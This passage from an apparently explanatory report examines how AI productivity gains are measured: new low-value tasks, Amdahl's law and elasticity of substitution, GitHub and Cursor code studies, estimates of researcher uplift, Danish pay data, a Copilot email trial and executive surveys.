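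A Cadillac task has an L-shaped demand curve, with almost no demand until the task takes very little time and then a great deal. The rectangle based on new tasks can then be larger than the true gain by any factor. One of the two economists, for example, began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Writing an app by hand would have taken him months, but he hadn't built these apps even after Cursor and Claude Opus 4 reduced the effort. So the apps can't have been worth more to him than the time they would have taken with those earlier tools, which is much less than months.

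Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, testing and exploratory work. The figure is rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* only offered answers in ranges 20 percentage points wide. METR (2026) looked at eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the time it would have taken to do all eight by hand.

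Suppose someone spends eight hours with Claude Code on work that would have taken 40 hours by hand, a fivefold speedup. Suppose also that she would have skipped 47% of that work, or about 19 hours, without AI. If AI sped everything up equally, she spent about four hours on the work she would have skipped, so it was worth at least that much to her but less than the 19 hours it would have taken by hand. Adding the other 21 hours, her day was worth between 25 and 40 hours of unaided work, a value uplift of 3.1 to 5 times.

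Estimates based on code have the same bias. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could have done that much by hand in a day, so at least some of the work would otherwise have waited or never happened. For this reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

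Cadillac tasks may still be worth a lot to an employer. The argument from demand depends on people having already chosen the most valuable work, but they may have skipped some of it because it was tedious or because they lacked the skill. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. An engineer who used to skip writing tests because it was tedious may have been leaving valuable work undone. A back-end engineer who builds a user interface with Claude might have needed weeks to do it alone, so the fact that he never tried is weak evidence that the interface had little value.

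### What an 80% saving per conversation can show

In their projection, Tamkin and McCrory weighted tasks by what people did before AI, but took the 80% average time saving from conversations with Claude, which are new tasks. METR points out that weights from the old tasks would normally make the result a lower bound. It still thinks the result is probably too high, because the tasks in the government's O*NET list are groups of tasks. One, for instance, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and "other documents."

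A hypothetical office worker spends ten hours a week on such documents. Before AI, she spent one hour on summaries and nine on delicate letters. AI makes summaries five times as fast to write but doesn't help with the letters. She starts summarizing things she used to leave alone, and soon spends three hours on summaries and seven on letters. She still spends ten hours a week on documents, but each of her conversations with Claude shows an 80% time saving. The projection would count all ten hours as five times as productive, a gain of 400%.

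Her old week's work now takes 9.2 hours, a 9% uplift on the old tasks. Her new week's work, including 15 hours' worth of summaries, would have taken 22 hours by hand, a 120% uplift. The uplift in value lies between these two figures. Cunningham's formula estimates it from how people shift their time between the faster work and the rest, and gives about 35% here.

A very large speedup in the conversations can accompany a very small gain in value if people shift far enough toward the tasks AI does fastest. This shift is separate from people's tendency to bring Claude the existing jobs it suits. It is also hard to see in category totals. Anthropic's staff reported slightly less time and much more output in almost every category of coding work where they used Claude, which could mean that Claude made the whole category faster or that people were doing many more of the quick, minor jobs within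 it.

Nobody has measured how much the mix of work changes within O*NET tasks, so METR's argument shows only that the projection could be far too high. Time diaries kept before and after adoption, with summaries and letters recorded separately, would help settle whether it is.

Even with good data on time use, the estimated gain depends on when the data were collected. Cunningham calculates how much total output rises when AI makes a tenth of a person's work five times as fast, for different elasticities of substitution.

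| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tenth is her time share before AI | Gain if it is her time share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that can replace other work, such as fact-checking and literature reviews. If so, a researcher who sees people spending a tenth of their time on AI-assisted work today, and assumes the share was the same before AI, will overestimate the gain.

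METR (2026) faced the same uncertainty when it tried to infer how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic from an eightfold rise in merged code. If code is a poor substitute for their other work, they must now spend less time coding and write code at least 23 times as fast, and their overall uplift is 2.75 times. If code is a very good substitute, they have nearly doubled their coding time and write only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

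### How this resembles the rebound effect

People who do more of a task because it has become faster behave much like households that use an appliance more because it has become more efficient. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient one would use 90 if run the same amount, but its owner runs it a little more and it uses 91, so she loses 10% of the expected saving. They regard the extra cooling as a gain to her, since she chose to pay for it. Society loses overall only if the harm from the extra pollution and other side effects exceeds that gain.

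The extra use shrinks the measured saving for the air conditioner, whereas extra tasks inflate the claimed saving for AI, because the evaluators make different comparisons. The energy evaluator reads the meter, which includes the extra cooling, and reports a saving of 9 kilowatt-hours. An evaluator using the AI method would estimate how much electricity the old machine would have needed for all the cooling the owner now enjoys. That is about 101 kilowatt-hours, so the saving would be slightly more than 10, and the more she ran the machine, the more she would seem to save.

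A timesheet is the closest thing to a direct measure of AI's effect, but it can miss gains in the value of the work. METR's engineer worked eight hours before she had AI and works eight hours now, so her timesheet shows no time saved, even though her work is worth 41% more.

More importantly, the change in behavior is larger in METR's examples than in the energy studies. Gillingham and colleagues put the direct rebound for driving and household electricity mostly between 5% and 25%, and the two weatherization studies found that it was minor for heating. In METR's examples, the engineer spends all the time she saves on more work. Evaluators can therefore often ignore the change in behavior when they study insulation, but usually not when they study AI.

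Workers can also use the time AI saves to work at an easier pace. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh asked Korean workers how AI had changed the time their tasks took and how much they produced. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, almost zero. They conclude that people took the gain mainly as leisure at work, which would not show up in an employer's output figures. But both answers are the workers' own estimates, and errors in either would also push the correlation toward zero, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the gain went to leisure.

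### When the order breaks down

The inequality depends on people knowing where AI helps. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and doesn't speed up pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. She moves two hours from documents to pull requests and finishes four documents and six pull requests. With AI, the old tasks would take her six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks would take ten hours by hand instead of the eight she worked, an uplift of 25%. By METR's rule for value, her day is worth only 22% more, which is below both uplifts, although the inequality puts it between them. If she had kept spending four hours on each kind of task, her day would have been worth 41% more.

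The developers studied by Becker and colleagues made this kind of mistake. AI also slowed them down, so the condition that AI makes no task slower did not hold in their trial.

METR lists other ways the order can fail. Someone may use AI on a job where it is still slow in order to learn how to use it, which lowers the uplift on new tasks now but may help later. Employees may choose tasks for their own reasons, and it is hard to give them an incentive to be as productive as possible. Some engineers at Anthropic keep the work they find exciting for themselves, whether or not Claude would do it faster. People also often divide their time into tasks arbitrarily. The office worker's uplift, for example, looked very different when all her documents counted as one task.

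The condition that doubling every task doubles the value can also fail. In the insurance office from the start of the report, the uplift on old tasks is about 3%, but if the supervisor can't sign any more settlements, the office settles no more claims than before.

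## Why faster tasks do not produce as much more finished work

The insurance supervisor who can sign only 100 settlements a week is a bottleneck, and most finished products have to pass through several. These bottlenecks are easiest to see in software, because developers leave dated records of almost every step between writing code and publishing a program.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a programming job takes ten hours, with three spent writing code and seven spent on planning, testing and review. If an AI tool makes the coding five times faster, the coding takes 36 minutes and the whole job takes 7.6 hours. A developer who spends the saved time on more jobs finishes 1.32 times as many (10 ÷ 7.6). If the coding took no time, the job would still take seven hours, and she would finish 1.43 times as many.

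In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The formula is the same as in the insurance-office example, but it uses speeds instead of time savings.

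Making the task instant instead of five times faster would save only another 36 minutes. Speeding up a larger share of the job helps far more. If a tool made 60% of the job five times faster, the developer could finish 1.92 times as many jobs.

The law assumes that she can spend the saved time on the slower stages, but the insurance staff couldn't sign settlements for their supervisor. It also assumes that the slower stages take as long as they did before. If the other seven hours grow by about a third because code written with AI is harder to check, the whole gain disappears.

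### When cheap work can replace other work

Amdahl's law also assumes that a job always needs three parts writing code to seven parts other work, however fast each part becomes. In practice, people do more of a task when it becomes faster. The developer can have AI build two designs and keep the better one instead of debating them for an afternoon, so extra code replaces some of the discussion. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, extra code replaces no other work, and the higher the elasticity, the more she gains by shifting her time toward the faster work.

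If she divides her time to best effect, her output grows by a factor of

(*s* × *k*^(*e* − 1) + 1 − *s*)^(1 / (*e* − 1))

where *e* is the elasticity. Setting *e* to 0 gives Amdahl's law. The formula breaks down at exactly 1, where the factor is *k*^*s*. The table applies it to a developer who used to spend 30% of her time writing code.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if coding is five times faster | Output if coding is instant |
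|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.32 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.25 | 1.37 times | 1.61 times |
| 0.5 | 1.44 times | 2.04 times |
| 1 | 1.62 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2.20 times | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, the gain has a ceiling however fast coding becomes. The choice of elasticity therefore matters more as AI improves. If coding becomes a hundred times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of a factor of 1.42, while an elasticity of 1 gives a factor of almost 4.

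### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents such as Claude Code edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work alone and return a proposed change.

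The researchers counted output at six stages. Developers write lines of code in files, save related changes together as a "commit," and then open a pull request. A project occasionally publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use. The table gives the increase in each count 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted the tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
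|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none | 30% |

The headline results are rounded sums of this kind. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with supervised agents added and by 180% with all three tools, while projects rose by about 50% and releases by about 30%. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed one group of developers going from no AI to all three tools.

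Autonomous agents increased pull requests by a larger percentage than commits. They open pull requests themselves, so they help directly at that stage as well as supplying it with more code. They can't publish releases, so the table has no figure for their effect on releases.

### How far to trust the GitHub figures

Developers often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy spell, which would make any tool look productive. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier who was active on the same date and had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. Using the earlier year also avoids comparing adopters with people whose own AI use went undetected. But the estimated effect of the tool then includes anything else that made 2025 a busier year than 2024.

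The researchers then ran the same test on two products without AI. Commits were 14% higher some months after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, which the researchers count as no lasting effect, and 23% higher after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Because Docker may itself make people more productive, the researchers treat 23% as an upper bound on the bias. That is small compared with the 109% for supervised agents, but more than half of the 36% for autocomplete. However, the autocomplete figure is not far above the 26% gain in completed tasks from the three field experiments with software developers described earlier.

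The averages give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. Gains were much larger for developers who had been doing little. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits were 21%, 62% and 7%, which total 90%, half the headline figure. An employer with full-time programmers should expect a gain closer to 90%.

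The release figure could be too low. The calculation needs a starting level to compare with, so it drops everyone who published nothing in the weeks before adoption. That leaves only 2,800 of some 17,000 Claude Code adopters and excludes anyone whose first release came about because of AI. A count of releases also doesn't measure their size, so a team that publishes on a fixed monthly schedule may put twice as much into each version and still show no change. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code adopters and roughly zero for users of Codex and of Copilot's supervised agent, though the Copilot estimate is very imprecise.

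All of this describes public code. Most company software is private, and it may go through more review before release, or less.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues treat the output of each stage as a mixture of two ingredients, the output of the stage before it and the developer's own effort. A pull request, for example, needs commits and also the work of fitting them together. When AI makes the first ingredient more plentiful, they assume the effort stays the same. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by

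(*w* × *A*^*r* + 1 − *w*)^(1 / *r*), where *r* = (*e* − 1) / *e*

Here *w* is the weight of the earlier stage's output and *e* is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort.

They fitted the formula to autocomplete alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must come from the extra lines. Starting from the 228% increase in lines, the single pair of values that best reproduced the gains at the other five stages was a weight of about 0.75 and an elasticity of about 0.25. With these values, the formula gives increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured).

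The estimated elasticity is low because most of the gain disappears at the first step, between lines and files, and the rest fades slowly. An elasticity of 1 would have produced a steadier decline. Taken literally, the fitted values imply that unlimited free code would raise releases by only 9.5%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so either agents also help at the later stages, as the researchers conclude, or developers put more effort into those stages once coding went faster.

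The elasticity estimate of 0.25 depends heavily on the 228% increase in code. Demirer and colleagues think wordy AI code can't explain the pattern for autocomplete because developers accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can accept suggestions longer than what they would have written. If useful code had grown to only 1.6 times its old amount instead of 3.3 times, an elasticity of 1 would fit the later stages better than 0.25 does. The assumption of fixed effort is also doubtful. Developers who save time on typing can spend it on review, and the formula would then attribute the results of that extra review to the code. The researchers call the exercise suggestive evidence, which seems right. The decline in gains from lines to releases is well documented, but the 0.25 estimate is sensitive to these assumptions.

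### More apps, but no more use of them

A software release has value only if people use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On the Google Play store, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not speed up.

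Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Poor quality could explain this, and so could the limits of people's attention. People have only a few hours a day to use apps, and app stores can show only a few apps near the top of their search results. The data are consistent with either explanation. They also cover only new apps, so they exclude any improvements AI made to existing ones, as well as software that companies write for themselves.

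### When fast coding makes later work slower

The stages that AI doesn't speed up can also grow. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor from METR's first trial, with 1,380 similar projects that never did. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, and the study identified them by the settings files that Cursor users leave in a project's code.

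In the first month, Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison implied they otherwise would have, but that increase was gone after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely mistakes rose by 30%, and the code's complexity, roughly the number of different paths a program can take, rose by 41%. Both increases lasted. Fast-growing programs tend to accumulate warnings and complexity, but complexity rose even after He and colleagues allowed for the speed of development. Projects that had built up more of both then added code more slowly.

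It's hard to reconcile the Cursor study, where the gain disappeared after two months, with the GitHub study, where gains lasted at least 30 weeks. The models had improved between the two. In the GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, by which time the Cursor data had ended. The Cursor study also followed projects, while the GitHub study followed people, who may spread their extra output over more projects. And some of the comparison projects in the Cursor study were presumably using other AI tools, so the study measures only what Cursor added beyond those tools.

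The Cursor result is therefore weak evidence that gains from today's agents will fade. It is better evidence that counting lines added in the first few weeks can be badly misleading, because the count includes the new code but not the later work of maintaining it.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The two results in the last section that METR drew from this rise come from a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, who estimated researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total output has grown. He presents the conclusion as his own and notes that others at METR disagree.

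Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up nothing else they do, and that they divide their time sensibly. With an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. For other elasticities, he calculates how fast people must now code to produce eight times as much.

| Elasticity of substitution | Code written per hour, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
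|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with the elasticity because faster coding comes with less time spent coding, and the two roughly offset each other. They offset so closely partly by luck, since the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has grown about 7.4 times.

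Kwa uses the same table to rule out very low elasticities. If the elasticity were zero, every piece of code would need a fixed amount of other work. Researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double that other work, so they could use only twice as much code, and an eightfold rise would be impossible. If it were 0.3, an eightfold rise would require them to write code 114 times as fast and spend 3.5% of their time doing it. Kwa finds this implausible and puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more.

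The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding matters far more than the elasticity. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. At an elasticity of 1, the uplift would be exactly 2 if the share was a third and 1.87 if it was 30%.

### Kwa's own doubts

AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of his model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because code per person went from 2.5 times the old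 level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful, like the Cadillac tasks described in the last section. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and reworking a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. His formula already allows for extra code being worth less, but people may write more of it than the formula predicts.

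Researchers may also divide their time badly. Coding can be more fun with AI than it used to be, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kwa expects this problem to grow as the tools get faster.

He thinks one or more of these would need to have a very large effect to bring the uplift below 2, and he gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. AI probably helps researchers with other work too, which would raise the uplift. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 would become 3.22.

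The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues gives a reason to be more cautious than Kwa. It found that lines of code grew to about 17 times their old level with all three generations of tools. Kwa's method, with half of the time spent coding and an elasticity of 1, would turn that into an uplift of about 4.2, but the same developers' releases grew to only 1.3 times their old level. Releases are an imperfect measure of value, and Anthropic's code has to be useful to a company that pays people to write it. Still, of the measures taken along the stages of software production, line counts are the least reliable guide to the final output.

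### Two different elasticities

Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 and Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 are compatible because they measure different kinds of substitution. The GitHub estimate measures how well the output of one stage in producing a published program can make up for a lack of human effort at the next. Kwa's elasticity measures how well more code can make up for less of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments.

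The same person may be able to substitute one task for another more easily in some work than in other work. A change to a program has to pass review before anyone can release it, and writing ten more changes doesn't remove the need to review the first. But a researcher who can quickly write the code for five small experiments may need less time to work out in advance which one is best. Kwa also lets researchers move their time between activities, while Demirer and colleagues hold effort at each later stage fixed. Neither paper's number would be safe to use in a forecast about, for example, law firms.

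Kwa's figure isn't very sensitive to this difference. Putting 0.25 into his formulas gives an uplift of about 2.5, but only if researchers now write code roughly 270 times as fast as before and spend 1.5% of their time on it.

### Research output and the pace of AI progress

Even a researcher who really produces 2.8 times as much may not make AI advance 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress depends on labor raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, so both claims can be right.

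In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans stayed involved.

This is what one would expect if AI speeds up some stages of research while others limit progress. But AI may still have helped, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without it. In that case, an unchanged pace would hide a real gain.

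Less than two months later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links it to a faster launch schedule, but a lab can launch models more often without improving them any faster over a year. AI may have started to contribute more between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help that the October report classed as too small to be significant. Because "a major factor" isn't a measure of how much faster the work went, the October finding remains the better evidence on the size of the gain.

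## What reaches pay, profits and national statistics, and how long it takes

When AI saves a worker an hour, she may rest, take on more work, or do the same work with more care. If she produces more and the firm sells the extra output, revenue rises. Her pay rises only if the firm shares the gain, and national output per hour rises noticeably only if a great many firms make similar gains. Researchers have traced some of these steps, mostly with tools from 2023 and 2024.

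### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish researchers can link a person's survey answers to the tax authority's monthly record of earnings and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to help, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and each time about 25,000 replied, from some 7,000 workplaces.

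Users reported that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours on average, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Experiments in the same occupations had often found gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard think that the experimenters picked the occupations with the most to gain and that many ordinary workplaces lack an experiment's favorable conditions. The experiments also mostly timed particular tasks rather than whole weeks of work.

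Humlum and Vestergaard compared the pay of chatbot users and non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users earned about 9% more where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more where it didn't, but they had earned that much more before chatbots existed. After allowing for this, the researchers found that the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero. Their 2025 paper, with records up to June 2024, ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), uses records up to December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2%. People who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no unusual pay rises either.

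The 2025 paper estimates that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. At that rate, a saving of 2.8% would raise pay by 0.1% to 0.2%, or roughly $50 to $120 a year on a salary of $60,000. A survey of this size would not detect so small a rise, but the data can rule out that workers received the whole 2.8%.

Most of the saved time seems to have gone into other work. Among users, 85% said they moved it to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. By contrast, the Korean survey described earlier found almost no link between time saved and extra output. Both findings rely on workers' own accounts of what they did.

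AI also created work. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users had new workloads because of them, and 8% had entirely new kinds of task. Where employers did promote them, about 17% of users had new kinds of task. Chatbots also created work for some people who don't use them. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

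Earnings did grow 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes, and chatbot users were more likely than others to have made such a change. But the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, and people often change jobs to get a raise, so not all of the 12 points can be attributed to AI.

The Danish result does not measure productivity, because the researchers had firms' revenue only up to 2022. If a firm's staff did 3% more work in the same hours for the same pay, its workers would look the same in the data as those of a firm that gained nothing, and the benefit would have gone to the owners or the customers. The comparison would also miss a change that affected users and non-users equally. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for one and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings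 in Denmark. The records are now two years out of date and end before coding agents came into wide use.

### Email is quicker, but meetings are as long as before

The Danish workers estimated the time they saved, but Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used software logs in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms randomly gave half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and the video-meeting program Teams. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

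| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

Among regular users, meaning people whom the offer led to use Copilot in at least half the weeks, email time fell by 31%. The average reduction for everyone with a license was 11%. A firm deciding whether to buy licenses for all its staff should expect a reduction closer to 11%. The true reduction may be slightly smaller, because the Outlook log doesn't record any time workers spend asking about their email in a separate chat window.

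Copilot users replied to as many email conversations as before, so they did the same email work faster. The logs don't record what they gained from this. The increase in uninterrupted time is partly a matter of definition, since spending less time in Outlook nearly always leaves more time outside it. The number of documents users completed as main editor rose only slightly, and the increase could have been due to chance. Dillon and colleagues could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not tell whether the documents got better.

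Workers used Copilot more in Teams, where it can summarize a discussion or tell latecomers what they missed, than in any other program, yet meetings took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. At the time, only about 12% of a typical participant's close coworkers had Copilot. Results were similar in teams with more licenses, but even there only 37% of coworkers had one on average, so the trial couldn't test what happens when a whole department changes its habits.

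Here the bottleneck is a group of people who would have to decide together to work differently, whereas in software it is code waiting for a reviewer.

### What the surveys of executives asked

Most of the evidence on profit and firm-level productivity comes from asking managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's annual survey, the source of the 80% of employees and 37% of organizations contrasted earlier. The 80% ticked "improves my productivity" in a list of possible experiences with AI at work. The 37% credited AI with some contribution to their organization's operating profit. Yotzov and colleagues asked senior executives about AI's effect on employment and sales per employee. In the revised version of their paper, 89% reported no effect on sales per employee and more than 90% reported none on employment. Headlines saying that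 90% of firms see nothing from AI probably come from these results.

| Survey | Who answered | What the survey asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries, May–June 2026 | AI's contribution to operating profit | 37% reported some |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, November 2025–January 2026 | AI's effect on sales per employee over three years | 89% reported none |
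| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US finance executives, late 2025 | Change in output per worker due to AI in 2025, chosen from ranges | +1.7% at small firms, +2.1% at large ones, on average |

The surveys disagree less than the last column suggests. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI. If only those firms reported an effect, the 11% that did amount to about one in six AI users (11 ÷ 69). The third survey's average gain of around 2% could also occur if most firms reported little or no gain and a minority reported a large one.

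### Why "no effect" is not a measured zero

Suppose a third of a firm's staff use chatbots and each saves 2.8% of their hours, the average for Danish users. The firm as a whole then saves about 0.9% of its hours. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the smallest increase an executive could choose was "1 to 5%," so this firm's closest answer would be "little to no change," which the researchers convert to zero.

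The executive also has to estimate what sales per employee would have been without AI, and most firms have no comparison group. When sales per employee rise 4% in a good year, a 0.9% gain from AI is hard to separate from the effects of price changes, new customers and staff turnover. A real gain may also leave sales per employee unchanged, for example if an accounting firm does the same tax returns in less time and passes the whole saving on in lower fees.

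Some of McKinsey's respondents may not know whether AI affected operating profit. More than a quarter of the people who answered its question about their own experience with AI were midlevel managers or had no managerial role, and many of them would have no way to trace a change in profit to AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard measured AI's effect on earnings in Denmark and found none, and their comparison group and confidence interval show how large an effect they could have missed. The surveys have neither, so they are equally weak as evidence of no effect and as evidence of a hidden gain. The effect could be anything up to the size an executive would notice, which is probably a few percent at many firms.

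Executives' forecasts deserve the same caution. Yotzov and colleagues' respondents forecast an average productivity gain of 1.4% across four countries, and the Americans among them forecast 2.25%. McKinsey's survey allows a rare check on such forecasts because it asked about staffing two years in a row. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said it had done so. The 552 people who took both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who answered doesn't explain it. In the 2026 survey, 39% of respondents expected a reduction.

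### Does the same tool give different results in different firms?

Some firms may install AI better than others, as some Illinois contractors did with insulation. Every firm in the Copilot trial had the same product and had volunteered to be an early user. On average, workers with a license used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest.

Dillon and colleagues tried to predict how often each person in the trial would use the AI tool. People's email, meeting and document habits before the trial explained 12% of the variation, their industry explained less than 5%, and their firm alone explained 26%. The researchers suspect that the firm mattered because of its training or management, which they couldn't observe.

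The Danish surveys give some idea of how much difference employer support could make. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots nor supplied one nor offered training, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Encouragement seemed to matter more than spending. Workers who got training or a company chatbot without encouragement reported smaller benefits, perhaps because some employers offer training mainly to prevent misuse.

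These employers chose their own policies, so firms with keener staff may have been quicker to encourage them. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of this in the firms' records. Characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement between employers of the same occupation. That makes a real effect of the policy more believable, although nobody records how keen the staff are. Even in the workplaces that did all three things, pay and employment followed the same path as elsewhere.

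McKinsey's evidence on this point is weaker than it looks. Tinkoff and colleagues identify "high performers," the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. But the same 92 people supplied both the profit estimates and the accounts of what their organizations did, and someone who has just led a large reorganization has a reason to think it worked. Profitable firms may also be better able to afford reorganizing.

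The Copilot range shows how much people used a tool, and the Danish and McKinsey figures show what people say they got from it. None of this evidence measures results the way the Illinois utility records did. Implementation very probably matters, but nobody can yet measure how much.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth sped up in the following decade. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that we should expect such delays from a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions.

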